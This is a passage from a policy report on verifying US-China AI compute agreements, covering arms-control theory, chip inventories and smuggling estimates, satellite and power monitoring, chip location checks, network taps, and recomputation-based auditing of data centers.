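- Day 3: Unexplained computing reaches 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, and triggers an alarm. The operator has 24 hours to explain it.
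- Day 4: If the explanation fails, inspectors compare the cluster's job records with its power use and network traffic.
- Day 7: They get deeper access, for this cluster and this period only.
- Day 10: The cluster pauses until the parties settle the matter.

By day 10 a cheating state would have completed just over a third of the run, and the other side would have 19 days left. The pause is reversible and fairly cheap, so it suits a finding that might well be false. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate, pausing 10,000 chips for a week costs about $3.4 million. The parties could agree to compensate operators who turn out to be innocent. Sanctions on a government are harder to undo and should wait for stronger evidence.

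The parties also need a way to decide who is responsible for a violation. A company might break the rule without its government's knowledge, or a customer might do so on a cloud provider's machines. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report, since a host government or cloud provider can reasonably be expected to notice a violation before a foreign inspector does. A government that promptly reports its own company gives some evidence of good faith, and other parties may suspect it was involved if it stays silent.

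### Enough access to reassure, too much to accept

More access would make checks faster and more certain. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat rivals' reluctance to grant it as the central puzzle. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why states spend so much on weapons, because a state could always prove its compliance by admitting inspectors. But inspectors who can see whether a base holds forbidden missiles can also see how to attack it.

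Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other monitors it and can reward it for holding back. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the other state can offer as a reward. G is the gain from becoming armed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from being caught and losing the reward. With invented values of S = 10, G = 40, k = 0 and λ = 0.1, monitoring must detect at least a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If arming is twice as likely to succeed in each period (λ = 0.2), it must detect at least 75% of them.

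This minimum level of openness is the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum. Monitoring must not reveal so much that the other state would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the deal. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal works. Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however tempting or rapid the cheating. If they are right, privacy technology for inspections could make possible some agreements that better detection alone could not.

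Two of the model's assumptions are more favorable than the conditions an AI agreement would face. The first is that there are no false alarms. The second is that everyone learns at once when a state has successfully armed, which is why λ appears on the left side. A state could keep a finished AI model secret, though, and without that λ, the required detection rate in the first example rises from a third to at least 44%.

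Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three historical cases, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction sustained suspicion and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general arms inspections because it feared exposing its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. The Cold War superpowers also mostly limited weapons they could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections in the rare cases where they thought inspections would expose little. Governments feared exposure in these cases, but a government that dislikes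 an agreement for other reasons can also use secrecy as an excuse.

The difficulty of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare 24 military technologies on two measures: how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, and how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Long-range missiles are easy to distinguish and have few uses, which favors arms control. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but also has few uses, so states could accept intrusive inspections without exposing much else. Warships have many uses but are easy to tell apart from civilian ships. Arms control is hardest for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as cyber weapons or drones. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", and states reached agreements on almost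 none of the technologies in it.

They expect AI to fall in the dead zone and efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". A military AI system may look like a civilian one until someone examines its inner workings, and that access could reveal secrets about many other systems. They suggest regulating behavior instead, because other states can observe its effects, but a state can then respond only after the damage is done.

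A compute threshold avoids part of this problem. It applies to every training run above a certain size, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a model is military. They still have to distinguish large training runs from other computing, and integration remains a problem because the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector checking its workload could learn which sites do secret work and how quickly the state could mobilize its chips in a crisis. Some of that exposure may be tolerable. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though the bases were obvious targets.

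### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections of suspicious sites. As Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

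In an invented example, a year brings 100 unexplained tremors, five of which are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits have a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits have a 31% chance. Inspectors who can pick the most suspicious tremors would do better. A government would still have to decide whether 31% is enough and whether the improvement is worth four more opportunities for espionage. Daley describes both numbers of visits as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

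People who oppose an agreement can exploit that uncertainty. Daley takes an example from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In cavity decoupling, a state muffles a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground hole. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban made the assumptions most favorable to a cheat and insisted that any remaining possibility of a hidden test was reason to reject the ban. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, where someone will always be able to describe a training run split among more sites than the verification system can track.

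Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They think it causes trouble only because states refuse the intrusive inspections that would satisfy skeptics at home. If they are right, less revealing inspections could win the skeptics over. But if domestic opponents can always raise the standard, governments also need to settle it before the final vote. Daley suggests testing claimed evasion methods against scenarios agreed in advance by the parties, with disclosed funding, independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It developed and tested verification methods later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but this took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI.

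### Separating evidence from secrets

Daley's other main proposal is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected party should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they weren't meant to see would not be enough.

A sealed device at a data center could, for instance, examine detailed records but report only once a week whether it had found an unexplained job above 10^24 FLOP, releasing 52 yes-or-no answers a year. A power meter read every minute from outside would release more than 500,000 numbers a year and might show when each experiment began and ended. Baker and colleagues similarly note that a confidential test with a simple "pass" or "fail" result leaves little room to smuggle out other information. The device should report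 on a fixed schedule, because a message sent whenever a job finished would reveal the timing of the laboratory's work.

Daley warns that a rival could combine even sparse answers with satellite images, hiring records and publications to estimate a laboratory's schedule, and could store the data until better AI tools extract more from it. He recommends testing how much a system leaks when it is questioned repeatedly and when its answers are combined with other data, and limiting how long anyone may keep the results. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but nobody has shown that filterability works across a whole agreement against a hostile state, and Daley calls the idea conjecture.

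He describes a cycle that arises without such protection, in which each improvement creates a new problem. A state that fears spying restricts access, which raises doubt about its compliance. Skeptics in the rival state cite that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis of monitoring data can make the cycle worse because it reveals more secrets as well as more violations.

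### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The IAEA's most demanding standards apply mainly to states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. Its comprehensive agreements cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. Nuclear-armed powers such as the United States and China have voluntary agreements, under which the agency selects sites from a list the state provides. An AI agreement between those two countries would require them to accept checks at home that are closer to those they have asked other states to accept.

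Physical differences also weaken the comparison with nuclear arms control. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, while the computing needed for a dangerous model falls as methods improve. But the comparison fails most seriously if a lead in AI could become permanent. Daley observes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, with each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons. There might be no such balance in AI if one side could win the race permanently.

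In the example of the two rivals, let *W* be the score for a successful secret race. Cheating yields a lower score on average than complying when the chance of detection exceeds (*W* − 3) ÷ (*W* − 1). Raising *W* from the earlier 10 to 100 increases this threshold from nearly 80% to 98%, well above the IAEA's "high" standard. Only detection before the secret race is complete would count, because a state that learned of the cheating afterwards could no longer catch up.

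Even an agreement that only provides warning, without setting limits, helps the state that is behind and weakens the leading state's advantage, so Daley thinks a state confident in its lead would have little reason to join. He considers reciprocal warning most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last.

The more a leading state would lose by losing a race, the surer it must be of winning before it prefers racing to restraint. If winning an open race is worth 10, losing it is worth -20, and shared restraint is worth 3, a state prefers to race only when it puts its chance of winning above about 77%. If two states each put their chance at 50%, both should prefer restraint. But if each believes it has an 80% chance, both will refuse restraint, although at least one of them must be wrong.

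## Counting AI chips and finding hidden ones

The more chips a state can bring together, the faster it could complete a forbidden training run, so the other side needs a count it can trust. Verifiers inventory the chips a state declares and search for any it leaves out. Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory rather than looking for secret data centers, since a training run spread over many small sites could escape notice. They would still monitor data centers, but they expect the chip count to be more reliable.

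### Building the inventory

The count starts on an agreed date, when each state declares the AI chips on its territory by model, serial number, owner and address. Before that, the parties have to define an AI chip, as American export controls already do. They also need a rule for chips that a company in one country rents in another. The simplest rule is for the host country to declare them and name the customer.

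The verifier then compares the list with records of production and sales:

unexplained chips = chips made at home + imports − exports − confirmed scrap − chips found on site

For the first count, these figures have to go back to when the oldest relevant chips went on sale. Later counts can start from the last confirmed total.

This comparison reportedly revealed a shortfall at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. According to press reports that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. About 50,000 chips, or 37%, were missing. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI computing, treats this as an allegation of smuggling and allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its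 Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Records can also overstate a stock of chips. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but Lau and colleagues note that none had shipped. A verifier who treated export licenses as deliveries would have searched China for chips that had never arrived. The comparison therefore needs delivery records as well as orders and licenses.

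Next, inspectors visit the sites, count chips and install cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are. They can check a random sample of the declared chips rather than every one. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips, but 1,000 of the entries are false because those chips are somewhere else. If inspectors pick 230 entries at random and ask to see the chips, they have a 90% chance of picking at least one false entry. If only 100 entries are false, they need about 2,300 picks for the same chance. They should also choose chips from the racks and look them up in the register, because checking entries can't reveal chips that nobody declared.

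New chips join the register at the factory. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues propose inspecting semiconductor plants to check how many chips they produce and whether the chips follow any agreed hardware rules. Whenever a chip is sold, the seller and the buyer should each report the sale, so that a missing report stands out. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, drafted regulations for an "AI chip notification requirement" in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

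An operator could easily hide working chips by reporting them as broken. In a stock of a million chips with a 4% annual failure rate, 40,000 fail each year. An operator who reports a 5% rate can remove 10,000 working chips as well, and the records will still balance. To prevent this, operators would have to keep failed chips until an inspector had checked their serial numbers and watched them being destroyed.

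Counting chips and finding hidden ones are both easier when there are fewer sites. A million chips would occupy 10,000 sites in groups of 100, but only 100 sites in groups of 10,000. Inspectors could keep cameras at the doors of 100 buildings, and they would have fewer shipments to follow. Once states have moved their chips into declared sites, as MIRI's draft treaty would require for clusters above 16 H100s, any large cluster found elsewhere is a violation, and inspectors don't have to prove what it was computing.

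Ownership of AI chips is already fairly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Registers at these five companies would therefore cover most of that computing power, although their chips are spread across many buildings. The disadvantage of concentration is that a government that expelled the inspectors would have a large cluster ready to use.

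### What a 1% error could hide

Analysts usually measure stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e. In May 2026, Josh You estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that the world total was around 20 million H100e. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the beginning of 2024, according to New York Times figures in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

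| Accounting error | Unexplained H100e in China | Unexplained H100e worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 116,000 | 2 million |
| 1% | 11,600 | 200,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,160 | 20,000 |
| 0.01% | 116 | 2,000 |

A 1% error in the world count could hide as much computing power as Colossus 1, the 200,000-H100e American data center that Epoch AI lists as the largest known in February 2025. A 1% error in the Chinese count could hide a cluster slightly larger than the one in the earlier examples, where 10,000 chips took 29 days to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. Under MIRI's limit of 16 H100s, the Chinese count would have to be accurate to about one chip in 72,500.

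These are worst cases, because the missing chips might be scattered or might not exist. If 11,600 chips were missing across 1,000 sites, the average site would be short by about 12, which could easily be clerical error. The same shortage at a single importer would need an explanation. Inspectors should therefore report where a gap occurs as well as its size.

Public estimates are nowhere near 1% accuracy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which draws on company accounts, analysts and press reports, gives ranges that mostly span a factor of two for individual types of chip. It also doesn't subtract retired chips. Epoch's ownership data put China's share of the world's computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which uses customs records and domestic production, puts it at about 10% since 2022. The two figures cover different periods, but on a stock of 20 million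 H100e, the gap between them would be about a million.

Inspectors with access to company records should do much better than outside analysts. They could also compare two independent estimates, one based on chip supply and the other on computing use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips China could have acquired, and a companion article works backwards from the computing that Chinese AI models need for training and serving users. If a country's AI services clearly used more computing than its declared chips could provide, inspectors would have grounds to look for undeclared ones.

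### Old, smuggled and domestic chips

Chips sold before tracking began are hard to count because nobody recorded their later movements. An owner who says that 500 chips failed in 2024 may have no proof, and an inspector may have no way to check. The problem grows each year that governments delay tracking. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, so a factory register that started that January would have covered about two thirds of the stock by December.

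Smuggling adds a much larger uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is wider than the official Chinese stock of 1.16 million.

Epoch used two methods to reach the estimate. First, it collected allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e, and adjusted for false claims and undetected cases. Its central assumption was that investigators had found about a quarter of the diverted computing power, a rate based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Second, it estimated sales on China's grey market from the number of sellers and the size of their deals. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The similarity of these results is reassuring, but some of the same cases appear in both, and neither method can detect a scheme that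 left no public trace.

Companies have a reason not to declare smuggled chips, because doing so could expose their suppliers and invite US penalties. An amnesty for chips declared by a deadline might help. The US government would have to accept that some buyers had profited from breaking its export rules, but without an amnesty the agreement would begin with perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips missing from the register.

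Chips made in China create a different gap, and closing it depends on access to Chinese factories. Epoch AI compared the chips' rated speeds and found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of China's AI computing power in the year before April 2026.

Inspectors can check what those factories report against the supply of memory. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI expects shortages of this memory to constrain Huawei's production until about 2028. If inspectors know how much memory China has made and imported, they can estimate the maximum number of finished chips. Smuggled memory or designs that use less memory per chip would weaken this check.

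### Searching for undeclared sites

Wasil and colleagues group verification methods partly by whether the suspected state has to consent. The table adds a rough estimate of the cluster size at which each method weakens, based on the power and space that chips need, not on field trials.

| Method | What it can reveal | Where it weakens | Consent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | New buildings, cooling equipment, waste heat | Below several thousand chips, or at concealed sites | No |
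| Power records | Large unexplained electricity use | Below about 1,000 chips at a busy industrial site | Not for intercepted grid data; yes for new meters |
| Customs, sales and bank records | Bulk purchases and missing deliveries | Small orders and domestic chips | Not for one's own records; usually for the other state's |
| Intelligence | Plans, orders and secret locations | No fixed size, but it needs a source with access | No |
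| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts and records | Projects with a few carefully coached employees | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Inside knowledge of a site of any size | Small, closely watched teams | Not to receive a report; yes for legal protection at home |

Satellites work well on a large building that nobody is trying to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the construction of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. Images showed land clearing in October 2023, and by June 2025 the first building appeared to be running, so another state watching the site would have had 20 months' warning. The evidence that it was running included colored streaks in the images, caused by moving fans on the cooling towers. Analysts estimated the building's capacity at 19,000 H100e and 42 megawatts.

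The pictures don't show how many chips are inside. Epoch estimated the capacity from cooling equipment, company disclosures, and information about which chips Huawei could obtain. It also assumed that about 76% of the racks were occupied, a figure reported for the wider area. By August 2026 it put the whole site at 81,000 H100e. If every rack had been full, the estimate would have been nearly 107,000. The difference is larger than the first building's estimated capacity.

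A cluster of 1,000 chips can fit in one large room of an existing building. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, it fills about 31 racks. Thermal images can reveal waste heat even when the equipment is out of sight, but Wasil and colleagues warn that a state could hide the heat by building underground or pumping it into a large body of water. A commitment not to interfere with satellites, like those in nuclear arms treaties, would make this monitoring more reliable.

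Electricity records provide another way to estimate the number of chips. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI notes that a data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s therefore needs about 14 megawatts, and a cluster of 1,000 needs about 1.4 megawatts. At a factory that normally uses 100 megawatts, the smaller cluster's power use would be easy to mistake for a change in production. A state could also put the chips inside a power plant, where their electricity use might never appear in grid records.

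Customs and bank records can identify the equipment before anyone installs it. A sudden rise in imports beyond what declared sites need would be suspicious, as would a large purchase by a company with no obvious use for the chips. Through its Blue Lantern program, the United States already checks buyers of American weapons before and after shipment, and Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting the program for AI hardware. Smugglers can respond with shell companies and smaller orders. In Epoch's list of alleged cases, a $120 million deal was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch still counts its 2,400 chips as diverted. Other sellers moved a few dozen chips a month.

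Spies and intercepted messages can expose a site too small for any of these methods to detect. An intelligence agency might learn of a secret purchase order, for example, and tell inspectors where to go. But the agency may not be able to show its evidence to the accused state without revealing the source. If an agreement requires proof before imposing penalties, intelligence may be more useful for choosing inspection sites than for settling disputes.

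These methods can fail at the same time. A modest underground cluster of Chinese-made chips beside a power plant would avoid foreign customs records and be hard to see from above, and its electricity use might not stand out. The state would still need people to build and run it.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors can interview engineers about where a shipment went or why a team moved to another city, then compare the answers with the register. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews because a determined government might block employees from contacting inspectors on their own. Interviewing everyone, including people with nothing to report, makes it harder for an employer to tell who disclosed a violation. Governments could still coach employees or keep the important ones away, so inspectors should choose whom to interview.

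The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 87% with 200 insiders and 18% with 20. The chances aren't really independent, since a government can vet the whole team and threaten all of them, but a large cluster is probably still harder to keep secret than a small one.

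Rewards can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. In one case that Wasil and colleagues describe, three people exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. The company paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

The US Senate has passed a similar measure for chip smuggling, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which then went to the House. Informants could receive 10–30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, from the Indian news site Mangalorean. The Commerce Department would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days, and employers could not retaliate against employees who lawfully reported violations.

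This would help the United States enforce its own export rules, but it couldn't protect an engineer in China who reported a secret government cluster. Chinese authorities could treat such a report as espionage, and an American who told Beijing about a classified US data center would face the same danger. For whistleblowing to work between the two countries, each would have to legalize reports to the agreement's inspectors. People would also need to trust the protection, and a law alone may not persuade someone whose family remains within the government's reach.

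### Checking a chip's location remotely

Site visits establish where a chip is only on the day of the inspection. Location verification could fill in the time between visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

maximum distance in kilometers = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

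A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometers of that server. A chip in Beijing would need about 45 milliseconds to reply. Its operator could make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but could not make the signal arrive sooner.

The Greek news site Liberal.gr explains that some experts prefer this method to GPS because GPS signals are easier to fake and often don't reach chips inside a data center. The method still can't reliably distinguish neighboring places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen, because ordinary network delays can exceed the difference in signal travel time. Scher and Thiergart are more concerned that someone could extract the chip's secret key and use it on a computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Beijing. Switching off or disconnecting a chip also stops the replies, so an agreement would need a deadline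 for replying, after which a physical check would be required.

Nvidia already has a version of this technology, called Fleet Intelligence. Software on the customer's machines sends monitoring data to a cloud service, and Nvidia describes a cryptographic check of the hardware's integrity. The software was optional when Nvidia introduced it, according to *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* (Tom's Hardware).

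On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI chips to use the service. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* reports that the service now covers more than 100,000 chips, a very small part of the world stock. Nvidia will also continue inspecting sites after shipment. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

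Legislation could make tracking much more common. The original Senate version of the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have required companies to add location verification to export-controlled chips within six months of enactment, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include a version in the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed. That version would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia and other companies had earlier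 argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible.

China has objected to tracking features in American chips. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, citing American calls for location tracking and claims that the chips could be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Even if they don't, Beijing has reason to distrust software that an American company controls and that helps the US government conduct audits.

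The American rules are also one-sided. The Chip Security Act covers chips sent abroad, while Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A mutual agreement would have to track the chips in the United States too, along with Huawei's chips and those Google designs for itself. Scher and Thiergart mention adding a separate processor beside each existing chip to report its location. If both countries could inspect the processor's design and manufacture, China would not have to rely on Nvidia's software, but both countries would still have to protect the secret key from the country housing the chip. Until they trusted such a device, they could use serial numbers, cameras and visiting inspectors, which need no tracking software inside the chip.

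## Checking what declared data centers are computing

After inspectors count the chips in a declared data center, they still have to check the operator's account of what those chips computed. The evidence is stored on the operator's machines, alongside the models, training methods and customer data that the operator most wants to protect.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, three of them technical. The technical layers collect evidence inside the chips, on the cables between machines, or from outside. Equipment farther from the chip captures less detail, but it also lets the verifier rely less on hardware that the other side may have designed.

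### Security features inside the chips

The chip that runs a job is the most complete source of information about it. Some AI chips already have secure boot, which stops a chip from starting unless its basic software is an approved version. A secret key inside the chip lets that software sign statements that outsiders can check. Baker and colleagues would use these features to make chips issue a certificate for every job, stating, for example, that a certain program and dataset produced a certain model. An operator could try to hide a job by throwing away its certificate, so each chip would also count the certificates it issues. If the count is 5,000 and the operator presents 4,998 certificates, the operator has left out two jobs.

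A related feature, Confidential Computing, protects data while a chip processes it. OpenMined used it in its demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and a verifier could use it to run a secret test on a secret model. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions.

These features require the verifier to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Under a US-China agreement, China would have to trust Nvidia and the US would have to trust Huawei. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting hosted by the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, current versions of Confidential Computing give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They are also typically unsuitable for running the largest models, which need several terabytes of memory. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's report that in 2024 researchers found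 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD.

As with location checks, someone might also extract the chip's secret key. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by measurable characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This would help establish which chip produced a report about a job, but not whether the report is true.

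Engineers can fix some flaws with new software, but flaws in the circuits usually stay for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Even on a perfectly secure chip, the approved software would have to distinguish the numbers in memory that are a model from those that are ordinary data, even if the operator has disguised them, and nobody has fully solved that problem.

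### Taps on the cables

A network tap is a device on a data cable that records the data passing through or commits to a record of it. Companies outside the AI chip industry could build taps, and engineers could add some kinds to existing data centers.

A tap's position determines what it can observe. The links between chips reveal the most about a training run, but they carry about a terabyte per second and are often proprietary or packaged with the chip. Tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data center. Links between servers are easier to reach and carry roughly a tenth as much data. A tap that stored all of it would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it would have to keep only a sample or process the data as it passed. The links between a cluster and the outside world carry users' requests and the model's answers, but not the model's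 calculations.

The verifier needs to know that a tap captures everything and that no other cable leads around it, while the prover needs to know that it isn't a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, openly published designs and supervised manufacturing, with inspectors dismantling a random sample of the finished devices. If the machines encrypt their traffic, the prover also has to make the decryption keys available to the checking equipment. The main unsolved problem is that no one has a complete method for showing, from the data exchanged between chips, that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

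### Power meters and other sensors

A power meter doesn't reveal the content of a model or a conversation, so it is the least intrusive of the three. The verifier has to trust that nobody has altered the meter and that the building has no hidden power cable or unmetered generator. Other sensors can record temperature or electromagnetic signals.

The difficulty is converting electricity into computation. Depending on the job and the software, an AI chip may use less than 1% of its computing capacity or around 90%. One method that Baker and colleagues describe uses the meters only to establish how long the chips were running, and then assumes that the declared work ran efficiently:

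chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable share of peak)

In the earlier example, a cluster of 10,000 chips performed about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. If the verifier believes that 40% is the highest rate anyone can achieve, the declared work accounts for all 24 million chip-hours. But if the operator has privately reached 50%, it can finish the declared work in 80 days and use the other 20 for a secret run of 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than eight times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. If the verifier assumes 50% as a precaution, an honest operator who achieves 40% appears to be hiding a fifth of its time.

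Another method compares the pattern of power use with what the declared job should produce, since different jobs load the chips in different ways. A cheating operator might be able to imitate the expected pattern while using fewer chips, and Baker and colleagues list this as a question for further research. They think off-chip checks suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

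### Following one request through MIRI's design

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes combining network taps with recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. MIRI published it as a working draft, and nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya assumes that both sides are states with the world's best hackers and that neither will ever trust a processor made by the other. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In Cankaya's design, the parts that both sides must trust do no computing. One example is a splitter made of fused glass fibers, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

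Suppose a user asks a chatbot to correct some code. The request enters a group of a few hundred chips whose only connection to the outside passes through a tap. The tap divides the data stream into blocks, without identifying the request within it, and computes a hash of each block.

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data that share a hash. This makes the hash a cryptographic commitment. Once the verifier has it, the prover can't substitute a different record without being caught, even though the verifier hasn't seen the record. A 32-byte hash can commit the prover to gigabytes of traffic. Someone could work out a short, predictable message by hashing guesses until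 one matched, so cryptographers often mix in a secret random number.

The check then proceeds as follows:

1. The tap sends its hashes out through a fiber that a splitter divides between the two sides. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap is sending nothing else.
2. The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest that says which hashes belong to which job. None of the traffic leaves the site.
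3. Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The selection happens to include the coding request. A one-way link carries the list into an isolated facility at the prover's site.
4. The prover supplies the original traffic, along with details such as the model and the software version. Computers in the facility confirm that the traffic matches the hashes.
5. The computers run the request again on the declared model and compare the result with the answer the user received. They also check whether the model was on the approved list and whether the request was for a forbidden use.
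6. If the computers agree, the facility releases a short result to both sides. When nothing is wrong, this may be no more than the list of hashes checked.

The isolated facility is a form of mutually verified data center, which both sides have inspected and trust to run confidential checks. Baker and colleagues describe a simple arrangement in which the verifier supplies and operates the computers, while the prover controls the building and limits what can leave it. Cankaya's design uses at least three sets of computers from separate supply chains. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. All of them receive the same data, and the facility releases nothing until their outputs match. If the verifier's computers included part of the prover's model in their output, it would differ from the others and the facility would block it.

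The facility might need only about three server racks, so it is more practical to guard closely than a whole data center. It also needs closer guarding, because the verifier's machines handle the prover's secrets there. Even a blocked message can carry information, because the delay caused by a deliberately wrong answer from the verifier's machine could signal a "yes" or a "no". The parties would therefore agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

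Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer supervise them. The small computer gives the fast chips the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer. A tampered chip can't copy an answer it has never received, so it has to do the calculation.

If the prover can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. A different answer on the second run is less conclusive, because it could come from a false declaration or a technical fault. If the three sets of computers disagree, no result leaves the facility and an investigation begins. Cankaya leaves its details to the parties, who would need something like the graded responses that Baker and colleagues propose for doubtful findings.

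The verifier can also recheck old records as its software improves. A state that cheats therefore has to evade both the tools available at the time and any developed while the records still exist.

### What 300 random checks can show

Recomputing everything would require about as much computing as the original work. A random sample costs far less and still catches cheating that is common enough. If a fraction *p* of the work units break the rule and the verifier checks *n* of them at random,

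chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance that every check misses is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the verifier has a 95.1% chance of catching at least one violation.

| Random checks | Chance of a catch if 1% of units break the rule | Chance of a catch if 0.1% break it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
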